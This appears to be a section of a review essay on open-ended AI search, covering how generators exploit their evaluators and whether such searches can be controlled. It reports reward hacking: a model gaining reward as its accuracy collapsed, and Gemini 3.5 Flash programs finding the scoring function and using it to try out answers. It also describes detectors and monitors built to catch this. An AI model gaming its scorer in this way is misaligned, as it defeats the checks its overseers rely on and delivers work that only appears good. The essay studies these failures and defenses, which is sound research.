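A small amount of independent evidence can stop a model from exploiting its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained for long enough on an evaluator's answers kept earning more reward while its accuracy collapsed. Including the true answer for 1 per cent of the problems prevented this. There is no true answer to how interesting something is, but there is for some parts of a creative task, such as whether a piece of writing follows its instructions. *RLMR* (2025) checks this separately and penalizes any piece that fails, however well written.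 It reports that this prevented exploitation.

Generators can exploit tests that run a program as well as judges that give an opinion, though running the program seems safer. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was supposed to write algorithms for scheduling cloud computing. Some of its programs instead located the function that scored them and used it to try out different answers. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while programs that didn't do this reached about 0.01. The researchers therefore discarded everything above 0.015, which would also have removed any legitimate program that scored that high.

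An evolutionary search makes such cheating worse, because a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore has a separate agent read each program's code and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents. Models can be good at detecting cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 raised one false alarm on clearly specified coding problems and missed no cheating that the researchers knew of. But many judges missed cheating on a problem with a faulty test, where what counted as cheating was debatable. Whether a story or a theorem is interesting is nearly always debatable, so the best outside check is probably to have people rate the results and never feed their ratings back into the search. This will show when the judge has failed, but not how to repair it.

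### Control and creativity

A search that produces useless stories wastes money, but one that designs software or robots could do harm. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that this risk is harder to manage in open-ended search than in ordinary optimization. A developer can reward a classifier for accuracy, but can only set up conditions that might lead to a stream of valuable inventions, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy without designing its products.

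Two gaps can arise. The search may reward something other than what the designer wants, and if it produces agents that learn, they may pursue something other than what it rewarded. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction and produced people who enjoy sugar and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues see some value in the second gap. They think much of what is valuable in human life, such as art and justice, exists because people stopped pursuing only what evolution rewarded. A designer who closed the gap completely might lose something similar.

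Unpredictable results also make it hard to know what to test for. Australia imported cane toads to control a pest, but the toads damaged the ecosystem without affecting the pest. But evolved systems can sometimes respond well to steering, as when breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate a downside of control by comparing a society where scientists study and publish what they like with one where an agency assigns their topics and limits what they share. The free society discovers more, including things it would have been better not to publish. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

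Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make the stronger claim that unpredictability is built into open-endedness. They start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which an open-ended system will always go on to produce something harder to predict. Checking today's finds therefore can't guarantee that later ones will pass, and guidance for the system needs constant updating. The argument is sound for an observer who stops learning, the case the novelty condition describes. But the definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, so it supports repeated checks. It doesn't imply that control must fail or that surprising finds will be harmful.

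One reply is that a human standard of interest can steer the search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing whether models of human preferences could guide open-ended evolution. Three years later *OMNI*, which Clune and Lehman co-wrote, presented its model of interestingness as a way to direct learning towards meaningful progress instead of aimless wandering. It did direct the agents' practice in Crafter. But people find many dangerous things interesting, and a new pathogen might score very highly. The search would need a separate standard for harm, which it could exploit in the same way. Strictness also involves a trade-off. A judge that accepts 22 of 23 proposals is difficult to exploit mainly because it steers so little, and making it stricter would push the search harder towards the judge's mistakes.

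Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that would measure steering and harm separately. A MAP-Elites program would have to find good candidates for one list of cells without ever producing a good candidate for a second list. In a simpler version, novelty search would look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall. Even that is difficult, because the program would have to predict what a robot will do before running it, whereas ordinary novelty search runs each robot to find out.
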